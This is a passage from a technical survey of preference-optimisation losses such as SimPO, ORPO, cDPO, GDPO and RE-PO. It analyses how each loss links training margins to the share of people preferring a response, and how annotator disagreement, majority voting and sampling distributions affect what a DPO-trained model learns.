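*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the hinge loss as a preference-training method. It applied the loss to raw log-probabilities, without dividing by the reference policy, and added a fine-tuning term to keep the policy close to its starting point. It set the target gap between the two responses' log-probabilities to 1. If we ignore the fine-tuning term, the policy writes the more popular response 2.7 times as often as the other, or 73% of the times it writes either, however large the majority is.

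In SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), "calibration" means giving better responses higher likelihoods, not matching a probability to a frequency. Zhao and colleagues evaluated the method by win rate. Human raters preferred summaries from the 770-million-parameter SLiC model to those from an earlier 6-billion-parameter RLHF model 66% of the time.

RRHF, another early method, uses a hinge with no target gap, according to the formula in Liu and colleagues' survey. On a divided pair, this term is smallest when the margin is zero, so the best margin doesn't even show which response the majority prefers. RRHF relies on a separate fine-tuning term to favour the best response. Tang and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring f to slope downwards at zero. For a smooth convex loss, this guarantees that the best margin for a pair has the right sign. The guarantees that Im and Li prove for noisy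 labels also concern only the sign, so they can cover the hinge too.

Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with all six losses and had Google's PaLM 2 judge 2,000 summaries. With a suitable β, the methods performed about equally well, although one of them discards information about how large each majority is.

### SimPO's target margin

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed the margin itself. They had found that DPO's implicit reward often disagreed with the average log-probability per token, which is closer to what guides generation. Among the training pairs in which the implicit reward favoured the winner, the average log-probability favoured the loser almost half the time. SimPO therefore uses that average as its reward and drops the reference policy. With |y| for the number of tokens in a response,

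r(x, y) = ( β / |y| ) · log π(y | x)

L_SimPO(π) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − γ ) ]

The target margin γ is the amount by which the winner's reward should exceed the loser's. Meng and colleagues recommend setting γ between 0.5 and 1.5 and β between 2 and 2.5.

For a divided pair, γ works against whichever response the annotator chose. The expected loss is p · log(1 + e^(γ−m)) + (1 − p) · log(1 + e^(γ+m)), and setting its derivative to zero gives

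p · σ(γ − m) = (1 − p) · σ(γ + m)

Writing u for e^m and clearing the fractions turns this into a quadratic equation:

(1 − p) · u² + (1 − 2p) · e^γ · u − p = 0

Its positive root gives the best margin. At γ = 0 the root is p/(1 − p), the same odds as in DPO. The next table gives the results at γ = 1.

| Share who prefer A (p) | Best margin without γ | Best margin, γ = 1 | What the logistic function returns |
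|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 68% |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 2.15 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 3.90 | 98% |

Across the recommended range of γ, the logistic function turns true support of 80% into anything from 85% to 93%. The information isn't lost, however. Solving the quadratic for p gives the correct link,

p = u · (u + e^γ) / ( u² + 2e^γ · u + 1 )

which anyone who knows γ can apply. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) puts SimPO and a DPO variant called ODPO into one loss with a target margin, and proposes margins that vary. If γ differs between pairs, each pair has its own link.

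Meng and colleagues' own formula for the preference probability, σ(m − γ), doesn't recover p either. At the best margin for the goldfish poems, it gives A a 76% chance of beating B and B a 4% chance of beating A, which leaves 20% for neither, because SimPO always counts γ against whichever poem is treated as the winner. γ therefore differs from a home advantage in sport, which Meng and colleagues compare it to and which *RainbowPO* (2024) also uses as a term for it. A home advantage belongs to one team before the match begins, so the two teams' chances still add up to one.

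Averaging over length creates a much larger gap between the implied probability and the policy's output. Suppose both poems have 100 tokens and β is 2. A margin of 2.15 then makes poem A more than 10^46 times as probable as poem B. No real training run would reach that ratio, but it is SimPO's exact optimum when a fifth of people prefer poem B, and a policy at that optimum would almost never write poem B.

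Meng and colleagues chose γ to improve win rates. In one Mistral-7B setup, setting it to zero lowered the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 16.8%. As γ grew, the reward identified the winner in held-out pairs more often, but the win rate rose and then fell. They suspect a trade-off between approximating the true rewards and keeping likelihoods well calibrated, and leave it to future work.

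### ORPO's odds ratio

ORPO also has no reference policy, and it combines preference training with fine-tuning in one stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, had observed that fine-tuning a model only on winning responses made the losing ones more probable too. To counter this, they take the geometric mean P of a response's token probabilities, convert it to odds, P/(1 − P), and compare the winner's odds with the loser's:

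L_ORPO(π) = E[ L_SFT − λ · log σ( log( odds(y_w) / odds(y_l) ) ) ]

L_SFT is the usual fine-tuning loss on the winning response. Without it, the odds ratio that minimises the loss for a pair would be p/(1 − p), which is 4 for the goldfish poems, and applying the logistic function to the logarithm of that ratio would recover p.

The fine-tuning term has a different optimum. Suppose the two poems have 100 tokens each and the policy writes nothing else. Fine-tuning on winners teaches the policy to write A as often as A wins, which is 80% of the time. The odds ratio is then about 7.3, which the logistic function converts to an implied probability of 88%. An odds ratio of 4 would require the policy to write A only 72% of the time. The full loss has its minimum between these two points, depending on λ, so the implied probability overstates the majority by up to eight percentage points. In this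 example, ORPO's output may be closer to the population's proportions than its implied probability is. Hong and colleagues were not aiming for either match. They used λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models and evaluated them mostly on instruction-following benchmarks with GPT-4 as the judge.

### Extending DPO to ties

All the losses so far assume that someone wins every comparison. Annotators sometimes can't choose, and developers often discard such pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replaced the Bradley–Terry model in DPO with two older extensions that give ties a probability of their own. In the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold α:

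probability that y wins = σ(m − α)

In the Davidson model of 1970, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

probability that y wins = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−m) + 2ν · e^(−m/2) )

Reversing the sign of m gives the probability of a loss, and the probability of a tie is one minus the probabilities of a win and a loss. Chen, Yang and colleagues set α to log 3 and ν to 1, so that two equally good responses tie half the time.

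The Rao–Kupper formula for a win is the same as SimPO's, with α in place of γ, so the 20% that SimPO assigned to neither poem can be read as the probability of a tie. At γ = 1, SimPO's formula implies that people call equally good responses a tie 46% of the time, but its training data contain no ties. Zhou and colleagues treat the missing probability as abstention. This makes the formula a coherent model of choice, but not a good description of those data.

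At ν = 1, the Davidson version gives a win probability of σ(m/2)² and a tie probability of 2 · σ(m/2) · σ(−m/2). The loss is therefore ordinary DPO at half the β, with each win counted as two votes for the winner and each tie as one vote for each side. If 60% of people choose A, 10% choose B and 30% call it a tie, training settles where σ(m/2) is 0.75, which is A's support with ties split equally. The margin alone can't recover the three separate shares, because at this margin the model predicts 37.5% ties rather than 30%.

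Chen, Yang and colleagues tested both new losses on translation and summarisation. For translation, a model wrote 32 translations of each sentence and an automatic metric scored them. The two translations furthest apart in score formed a clear pair, and the two closest formed a tie. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation as the winner, kept the policy closer to the reference but lowered its quality. The new losses used the same pairs without that drop in quality. Since the ties came from automatic scores, the experiments don't test whether either preference model predicts how often people decline to choose.

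### What "calibrated" variants calibrate

DPO constrains only the difference between two implicit rewards, so training can lower the probability of both responses as long as the loser's falls faster. Cal-DPO, or calibrated DPO (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), adds two squared penalties to the DPO loss. They pull log(π/π_ref) towards 1/(2β) for the winner and −1/(2β) for the loser. In the training run plotted in the paper, the winners' implicit rewards fell below zero under DPO but stayed positive under Cal-DPO.

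They define calibration as putting the implicit reward on the same scale as the true reward. But with only comparisons to learn from, they assign every winner a reward of ½ and every loser −½, regardless of how many people agreed. Write h for the difference between the two log-ratios, which Cal-DPO's formula passes through the logistic function without multiplying by β. If both texts are rare enough for the policy to adjust their probabilities freely, the best h satisfies

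h + σ(h) = p + (2p − 1)/β

At p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, h is 5.8 and σ(h) is 99.7%. One can still solve the equation for p, but the usual reading is less accurate with the calibrated loss than with DPO's.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses "calibration" in another sense, to mean the agreement between a model's confidence in an answer and the chance that the answer is correct. It points out that DPO fits preference probabilities, not output probabilities, and argues that this makes the policy overconfident in the responses it prefers. A policy could be overconfident in this way and still imply the right preference probability for every pair.

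### From one pair to many

The best margins above hold for one pair in isolation. In a real dataset, the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C must equal the margin of A over C, so a link gives exact probabilities for all pairs at once only if the best margins also add up in this way.

When the population fits the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring A to C equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C. Any fixed multiple of the log-odds adds in the same way, so the logistic, exponential and Savage losses all recover p* in such a population, under the same conditions as DPO. IPO's margins generally don't add this way, so it recovers differences in average win probability instead.

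SimPO's margins fail to add up even in a Bradley–Terry population. Suppose 80% prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 94% prefer A to C. At γ = 1 the best margins are 2.15, 2.15 and 3.72, but the third would have to be 4.31 for them to add up. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best margins that do add up imply 79%, 79% and 96% under SimPO's correct link. This error is small compared with that from using the wrong link. With the hinge loss, the margins in the same population are 1, 1 and 2. The margin between A and C would still be 2 if only 80% preferred A to C, so its larger size doesn't show broader agreement.

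## What can be estimated from one label, a few labels or a majority vote

A loss with the right link recovers p* only if the labels carry enough information about p*, and most pairs have very few labels. Suppose p* is 0.8 and a pair has three labels. The estimate p̂ can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so it can't equal 0.8, and about half the time the annotators are unanimous, which makes it 0 or 1.

### How quickly the estimate improves

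The average of p̂ over many possible draws of annotators is p*, so p̂ is an unbiased estimate. With k labels, its variance is p*(1 − p*)/k. For the goldfish poems, the typical error is 0.40 with one label, 0.23 with three, 0.13 with ten and 0.04 with a hundred. Getting within five percentage points of p* with 95% confidence takes about 250 labels for this pair alone.

The margin is harder to estimate than the share. Under DPO, unanimous labels imply an infinite margin, and even ten annotators are unanimous 11% of the time. Laplace's rule keeps the margin finite by adding one imaginary vote for each response, so three votes out of three give an estimate of 4/5, and one out of one gives 2/3. However, this correction is the right size only if every value of p* was equally likely beforehand.

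### Pooling single labels

One label per pair can be enough to estimate the population's preference if many pairs resemble each other. Suppose 1,000 people each compare a different pair of poems, one cheerful and one melancholy, and 80% of the population prefers the cheerful poem in every pair. About 800 labels will favour the cheerful poem. Log loss is linear in the label, so the average loss over these single labels has the same expected value as the loss computed with p*. If a model gives all 1,000 pairs the same margin, its loss is lowest when that margin is near 1.39, and the probability implied by that margin will usually be within 2.5 percentage points of 80%.

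A model that can memorise each pair loses this benefit, because it can push every margin towards infinity in the direction of that pair's one label. Its implied probabilities for the more popular poem still average about 0.8, but each one is wrong, and for about 200 pairs the model gives the less popular poem a probability close to 1.

Pooling also produces wrong estimates when the pairs differ in ways the model doesn't capture. If half the pairs have a p* of 1 and half have a p* of 0.6, a model that can't distinguish them learns 0.8 for all of them. That model is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of labels agree with its 80% predictions, yet it is wrong about every pair. A calibration test on single labels therefore can't show that a model has recovered p* for each pair.

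### What a majority vote changes

Developers who collect several labels often keep only the majority's choice. If p* is 0.6 and five people vote, the majority favours y with probability 0.683. A loss that recovers probabilities from individual labels will recover 0.683 from these majority labels. The distortion grows with the number of voters:

| p* | 1 voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
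|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |

So adding annotators makes p̂ more accurate but makes the majority label a worse guide to p*. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for classifiers in general. Its theory predicts that majority-vote training becomes worse calibrated as the number of labels per item increases, and that only training on all the individual labels gives calibrated probabilities. Someone who knows the number of voters could in principle use the table to recover p*, but for large majorities a small error in the fitted probability becomes a large error in p*.

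Majority labels also change which response ranks first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Across all pairs, red wins 7 individual votes, blue 6 and green 2. A reward fitted to those votes ranks red first and implies that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do. With majority labels, blue beats both other colours and ranks first.

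In the limit of many voters, every label records the population's majority preference. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such labels produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in majority contests, regardless of margin. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that ties are common under this rule. In a three-way cycle, for example, every response beats exactly one other. A response that beats every rival, like blue, has an infinite fitted reward, so a model trained by exact DPO would produce only that response.

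With a small panel, the result lies between the two rules, and the panel's size can change the winner even when the population's preferences stay the same. Suppose a large population has the same 40:60 split over the colours, and developers draw a fresh panel for each pair. With panels of three, red still has the highest average win rate (0.68, against 0.65 for blue). With panels of five, blue has the highest (0.68, against 0.66 for red).

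*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if one evaluator labels each comparison. The majority here is among the labels collected for that comparison, so it is just the one evaluator's label, and the result doesn't show that RLHF respects the population's majorities. For the goldfish poems, a single label contradicts the population's majority one time in five.

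### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the vote share instead of discarding it. Conservative DPO (cDPO) puts p̂ straight into the loss, where m is the margin of y over y':

L_cDPO(π) = −E[ p̂ · log σ(m) + (1 − p̂) · log σ(−m) ]

For a single pair, this loss is smallest when σ(m) = p̂. If p̂ is a vote share, it is the same as the ordinary DPO loss with every vote entered as a separate record, except for the weight given to each pair. Averaging the votes therefore adds no information. A soft label improves on a single hard label only when it contains more votes or comes from a model that has learned from other comparisons.

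Furuta and colleagues, in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), argue that matching p̂ makes for worse text. Their alternative, GDPO, replaces the winner's probability with a weighted geometric mean of both responses' probabilities, π(y)^p̂ · π(y')^(1−p̂), and swaps the weights for the loser. They do the same for the reference policy and ignore the normalising constants. After taking logarithms, only a factor on the margin remains:

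L_GDPO(π) = −E[ log σ( (2p̂ − 1) · m ) ]

An evenly split pair has a factor of zero and drops out of training. A unanimous pair has a factor of one, which gives ordinary DPO. At the start of training, GDPO and cDPO give each pair the same weight, p̂ − ½. cDPO's weight falls to zero at a margin set by the vote share, which is 1.39 for the goldfish pair. At that margin GDPO's weight is still 0.18, close to the 0.20 of DPO on a hard label for A. In GDPO the vote share sets how fast the model learns from a pair, and for any p̂ above ½ the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. GDPO therefore wouldn't recover p* for a pair even if developers supplied the exact value.

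Furuta and colleagues tested the methods on PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. To get soft labels, they asked the larger PaLM 2-L which of two responses was preferable, took the probabilities of its two possible answers, and averaged them over both orders of presentation. Most of these labels lay between 0.95 and 1 on the standard public datasets, so the team created pairs with labels nearer 0.5 by matching winning responses with PaLM 2-L's own. They also made a dataset of everyday plans, such as the steps for going to see a film, and a skewed version that excluded labels of 0.8 or more. The table shows how often each trained model's responses beat PaLM 2-L's.

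| Dataset | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Everyday plans, skewed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

GDPO won most often on all five, and cDPO did worst where divided labels were most common. PaLM 2-L, which had supplied the labels, was again the judge, so these figures measure how often that model preferred each method's outputs.

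The same experiments also tested how well the trained models predicted preferences. On pairs like those in training, all three methods predicted PaLM 2-L's choice well. When one of the responses came from GPT-4 instead, DPO's accuracy fell from 94% to 62%. cDPO had the best average accuracy across the test sets, even though its text won least often. Furuta and colleagues call this an objective mismatch and illustrate it with a toy problem of 100 actions, in which cDPO fits the preferences accurately but leaves much of its output in a low-reward region where the reference data were dense. The toy problem is weak evidence against matching p̂, because it fixes β at 1, and a smaller β would move cDPO's output towards the high-reward actions without changing the preference probabilities at its optimum.

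### Robust variants

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the worry that p̂ itself may be wrong. Their method, DPO-PRO, trains against the least favourable probability within a set distance of p̂:

p̃ = p̂ ± √( ρ · p̂(1 − p̂) ), cut off at 0 and 1

DPO-PRO shifts p̂ away from the response the policy currently favours, and ρ sets the size of the shift. At ρ = 0.1, a p̂ of 0.8 becomes 0.67 once the policy favours A, so training settles at an implied probability of 67%. For a p̂ of 0.6, the range runs from 0.45 to 0.75. Because this includes an even split, the best margin is zero. DPO-PRO thus understates majorities by design and ignores narrow ones. With ρ = 1/k, the shift equals one standard error of a vote share from k people.

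With a single label, however, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. The method gives no protection when p̂ is least reliable, unless developers first replace the label 1 with something like 0.9.

The experimental results are mixed. In the first task, Phi 3-mini was trained on soft labels from a reward model, with some preferences flipped. With no flips, the best DPO-PRO setting won 32.6% of comparisons by the reward model's scores, against 29.8% for DPO. With a 30% chance of a flip, DPO did slightly better, 28.2% against 27.8%, although the paper's text claims an advantage for DPO-PRO at every noise level. With a 60% chance, DPO-PRO did better, 24.1% against 21.8%. But flipping preferences 60% of the time reverses the majority on every pair, so a method that learns less from its labels is bound to look good there. In the second task, designing reward functions for a maternal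 health programme, DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35% to 64% when the labels became noisier, which is hard to explain except by chance or an unstable evaluation.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, put the error in the annotators. They assume that each pair has one noise-free preference and that annotator j reports it with probability η_j, the annotator's reliability. Training alternates between two steps. First, for each label, it computes the probability that the label is correct:

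w = p · η_j / ( p · η_j + (1 − p)(1 − η_j) )

where p is the policy's implied probability for the response that the annotator chose. Then it updates the policy with weight w on the label as given and 1 − w on its opposite, and sets each annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels. (In practice it uses a running average over small batches.)

If people simply differ in taste, this method treats their disagreement as error. Suppose 80% of labels favour poem A and the model assigns every annotator a fixed reliability of 0.9. The best-fitting estimate of the preference for A, p, then satisfies 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.8, which gives p = 87.5%. At a reliability of 0.8, p rises to 100%, and the model counts every vote for B as a mistake.

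The method raised benchmark scores. Cao and colleagues trained on MultiPref, a public dataset whose training split has 227 identified annotators. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. On another dataset without annotator identities, where they treated all labels as one person's, the win rate for DPO on Mistral-7B rose from 28.5% to 35.5%. Most of that gain depended on starting the reliability at 0.9; starting values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave between 30.9% and 31.4%. The estimated reliabilities tracked the true ones in a controlled test, but the errors in that test were artificial noise of the kind the model assumes.

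RE-PO descends from the Dawid–Skene model of 1979, which estimates correct answers and raters' error rates together. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) examined 39 human datasets and found that such models were overconfident and majority voting was underconfident. Overconfidence and underconfidence are suitable terms for questions with a right answer, where an 80% vote share can justify more than 80% confidence that the majority is correct. For the goldfish poems, the 80% share is itself the quantity of interest.

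### How often annotators disagree, and why

Whether annotators dissent by mistake or because their tastes differ is partly an empirical question, which can be studied with datasets such as MultiPref. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed its 10,000 pairs, each labelled by four annotators, and 12,000 pairs from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, each labelled by three to five. They called a pair divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless they all reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators on both sides thought their choice was significantly better. The public release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who trained on it saw a more united population than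 NVIDIA had found.

The team then read samples of divided pairs and recorded the causes, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting accounted for 20% and 32%, ambiguous prompts for 20% and 22%, and factual errors and broken outputs for 14% and 24%. When asked whether gold or silver makes the better gift, for example, one model wrote 356 words and another 53, and people reasonably differ over which they want. The researchers agreed only moderately with one another about causes, so the percentages are approximate, but taste and ambiguity were clearly more common causes than mistakes. RE-PO may therefore assign a low reliability to an annotator who just prefers short answers.

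Reward models largely fail to detect these divisions. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B, some on majority labels and some on every individual label. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the average probability for the response with the higher reward was 0.79 with majority labels and 0.67 with individual ones. Individual labels made the model less confident, as the arithmetic of voting predicts, but didn't improve detection of divided pairs. If a model had recovered p*, small reward gaps would mark the pairs on which people split. The team scored how well the models detected these pairs, with 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing. Majority-label models scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2; individual-label models scored 0.44 and 0.49.

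So the guarantee that log loss recovers p* from individual labels did not hold for these networks and datasets. The networks were reward models rather than DPO policies, but DPO fits its margins with the same loss. Models that predict a spread of rewards for each response scored higher, up to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, but these scores are still far from reliable.

Automatic judges also miss disagreement between people. With a standard judging prompt, a language model named a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs on which people agreed and 73.8% of those on which they were divided.

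### Judges that predict a vote share

A judge could instead report the share of people who would choose each response. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to state this share as a probability. They compared supervised training on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, using the vote share as the target, with reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one label each. Both methods therefore used 50,000 labels. The reward in reinforcement learning was 1 − (q − label)² for a stated probability q. The squared term is the Brier score, which, like log loss, has its best expected value when q equals p*.

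Training on many pairs with one label each predicted vote shares more accurately than training on fewer pairs with ten labels each. The test measured mean squared error against vote shares from ten labels on each of 1,000 pairs. For Gemma, the error was 0.076 with single labels and 0.097 with ten per pair. For Qwen, it was 0.089 with single labels and at best 0.103 with ten per pair. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of pairs, but the training method also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. When the reward was logarithmic, like DPO's loss, single labels gave an error of 0.119 on Qwen, which was worse than ten per pair.

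The errors are also still large. A mean squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical error of 28 percentage points, though some of that is noise in the ten-vote targets. Rescaling the untrained Gemma judge's confidence alone reduced the mean squared error to 0.084, which was most of the improvement achieved by the best trained version.

All the training and test labels came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which answered each time in a randomly chosen persona. The vote shares therefore describe how that model's answers vary across personas, and nobody has shown that people vary in the same way. In a check on 1,000 pairs, each labelled by three people, the Gemma judge trained on the Brier reward agreed with the human majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. Agreement with the majority tests how the judge ranks each pair, but it doesn't show whether 80% of people prefer an option when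 the judge predicts that 80% will.

### Who the annotators are

More labels reduce the random error in p̂, but they don't correct for a pool of annotators that differs from the population. Suppose 90% of younger people and 60% of older people prefer poem A, and the population is half young and half old, so p* is 0.75. If nine annotators in ten are young, p̂ converges to 0.87 as the developer buys more labels.

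If the dataset records each annotator's age, developers can reweight the labels by counting each older annotator five times and each younger one about 0.56 times. This restores 0.75 on average, but 1,000 weighted labels are then only as informative as 360 from a representative sample. Reweighting also corrects only for recorded traits, and many preference datasets don't even record which labels came from the same person.

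That omission matters because one person's labels are not independent evidence about a population. MultiPref has about 40,000 labels from 227 people. If 60% of a population always prefers short answers and the rest always prefer long ones, one label from each of 40,000 randomly chosen people would estimate that share with a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point. With 227 randomly chosen people, the standard error would be about three points, however many labels each person gives.

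Developers with a limited budget can choose whose labels to buy. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to predict each person's choices from a profile, and replace the predictions with human labels for a fifth of the comparisons. The predictions are worse for some people than for others. The method estimates how much each human label would reduce the error in a person's training data, and gives priority to people whom the predictions represent badly and to any group the developer designates. The researchers then train with DPO on the human labels, using the predicted probabilities as soft labels for the other comparisons.

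Replacing that fifth closed 75–86% of the gap in predictive accuracy between training on predictions alone and on true labels alone. These training experiments used synthetic preferences, so the gains for real people, whose choices may fit their profiles less closely, are still unknown.

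## What a single implicit reward learns when people disagree

With enough labels from a representative sample of annotators, p̂ would converge to p* for every pair. The annotators would still disagree with one another, but DPO describes them all with one implicit reward per response. Its guarantee assumes that the population as a whole follows the Bradley–Terry model, which may not be true even if each person follows it.

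### Why a mixture need not fit

Suppose half of all readers are indifferent between three poems and choose at random. The other half prefer A to B with probability 0.8, B to C with probability 0.8, and A to C with probability 0.94. Each half fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Together, readers prefer A to B 65% of the time, B to C 65%, and A to C 72%. If the combined preferences also fit the model, the first two figures would make the third 78%.

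Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove the point with a test on three responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probabilities of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A have the same product as the probabilities of the reverse preferences, because the rewards cancel. For the pooled readers, the products are 0.118 and 0.088.

Pooling people's choices can even produce a cycle. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) describes a population of three groups. The odds of choosing A, B and C are 100:10:1 in the first group, which has 40% of the people, and 10:1:100 and 1:100:10 in the other two, which have 30% each. Each group follows the Bradley–Terry model, yet across the whole population 64% of choices favour A over B, 64% favour B over C, and 55% favour C over A.

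The annotator's group affects the label but isn't part of the model's input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call any such influence hidden context. It includes the annotator's identity, the criterion the annotator was applying, facts that only the annotator knew, and momentary lapses of judgement. The model can't observe these things, so it has to average over them, and the logistic loss determines how.

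### The average win probability survives

Take one prompt, draw both responses of every pair independently from μ, and suppose that labels are unlimited and each response can have any reward. The expected loss is

L(r) = −E_{y,y'∼μ}[ p*(y ≻ y' | x) · log σ( r(y) − r(y') ) ]

The reward of y affects this loss both when y wins and when it loses. Against a rival z, raising r(y) lowers the loss from wins at the rate p*(y ≻ z) · (1 − σ) and raises the loss from defeats at the rate (1 − p*(y ≻ z)) · σ, where σ is the implied probability that y beats z. The net effect is σ − p*(y ≻ z), so the derivative is

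∂L/∂r(y) = μ(y) · E_{z∼μ}[ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) − p*(y ≻ z | x) ]

At the minimum it must be zero for every response that μ can produce, which gives

E_{z∼μ}[ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) ] = p*(y ≻ μ | x)

The left side is the model's average implied win probability for y, and the right side is the true average. The two are equal for every response, however badly the model fits individual pairs.

Let F(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over rivals z. F is strictly increasing and is the same function for every response, and the left side above is F(r(y)). So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when its average win probability, or Borda score, is higher.

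Shirali and colleagues carry the result over to DPO's implicit rewards, whose order doesn't depend on β.

For the pooled readers, with all three poems sampled equally often, the fitted model implies 63% for A over B, 63% for B over C and 74% for A over C. The true figures are 65%, 65% and 72%. Each estimate is off by two percentage points, but A's errors against B and C cancel, as do C's against A and B, and the model ranks the poems correctly.

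This averaging discards a lot of information. Ten responses have 45 pairwise probabilities but only ten average win probabilities, and nine of those determine the tenth, because the ten always average ½. Any two populations with the same averages produce the same rewards, even if their pairwise probabilities differ for every pair.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equality to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments, and list several later rediscoveries, including one by Bradley and Terry. All of these versions assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) came closest to the modern statement, which drops that assumption. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the theorem to RLHF and showed what it implies when hidden context affects the labels.

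Two of its conditions matter in practice. The first is that a finite minimum exists, which developers can guarantee by adding a penalty on squared rewards. Procaccia and colleagues show that with this penalty, the true average equals the implied average plus a term proportional to the reward, so the order is preserved but the two averages are no longer equal.

The other condition is that both responses come from the same μ. If developers choose pairs in some other way, such as always pairing a large model's response with a small model's, the equality still holds for each response against the responses it was actually compared with. But F differs from one response to the next, so the ordering can fail, much as a chess player can win most games against weak opponents and still deserve a low rating.

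### A majority cycle

The theorem explains why the fitted rewards are all equal in the three-poem cycle described earlier, where two thirds of people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Under uniform sampling, each poem ties with itself, wins one contest with probability 2/3 and wins the other with probability 1/3. Its average win probability is

( 1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3 ) / 3 = 1/2

Because every implied preference probability is 1/2, the fitted model is identical to one trained on a population that is indifferent between the poems. It also predicts labels no better than a coin toss. Its expected loss on a pair of different poems is 0.69, while a model that used the true probabilities would achieve 0.64. More labels can't close this gap, because no set of rewards fits better.

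Now let μ draw C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each. People's preferences are the same as before, but wins against C now count for more in the average, which helps B because most people prefer B to C. The average win probabilities become 0.54 for B, 0.50 for C and 0.46 for A. The fitted model now implies that 42% of people prefer A to B, but the true figure is 67%.

### Dependence on the sampling distribution

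If everyone shared one set of Bradley–Terry rewards, μ could not affect the order, since a response with a higher true reward does better against every rival. Disagreement removes this protection, even without a cycle. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people and these rewards:

| Response | Reward for the first type | Reward for the second type |
|---|---|---|
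| y1 | 6 | 3 |
| y2 | 1 | 9 |
| y3 | 4 | 4 |

Across the two types, y2 beats y1 by 50.2% to 49.8%. But y1 beats y3 57% of the time, while y2 beats it only 52% of the time, so y1 looks better the more often y3 appears in the comparisons. When y1 and y2 are sampled equally often, DPO ranks y2 first if y3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses and y1 first if it makes up 4%, with the switch at about 3.7%.

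A change of two percentage points in sampling would have a barely noticeable effect on the policy. Near the switch, y1 and y2 have almost equal rewards, so with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the trained policy produces them about equally often on either side of it. A larger change in sampling matters more. If all three responses are equally common in the data, a policy trained with the same settings produces y1 almost twice as often as y2, although slightly more people prefer y2.

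The ranking also depends on how consistently the annotators choose. If they choose more erratically, so that every reward difference has half its former effect on their choices, y2 returns to first place under uniform sampling, even though the rewards are unchanged.

Shirali and colleagues stress that none of this comes from a shortage of data. Their examples assume unlimited labels and comparisons between all the responses. A developer who collected ten times as many labels with the same μ would only estimate the same μ-dependent ranking more precisely.

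### How often the ranking changes in opinion surveys

Shirali and colleagues used 19 Pew Research Center surveys to test whether such reversals are common outside constructed examples. They divided respondents by party leaning and treated the answer options for each question as the responses. They estimated each group's rewards from the share of the group that chose each option, then used those rewards to compute pairwise preference probabilities. Finally, they searched for the smallest departure from uniform sampling that would change how the options rank by average win probability.

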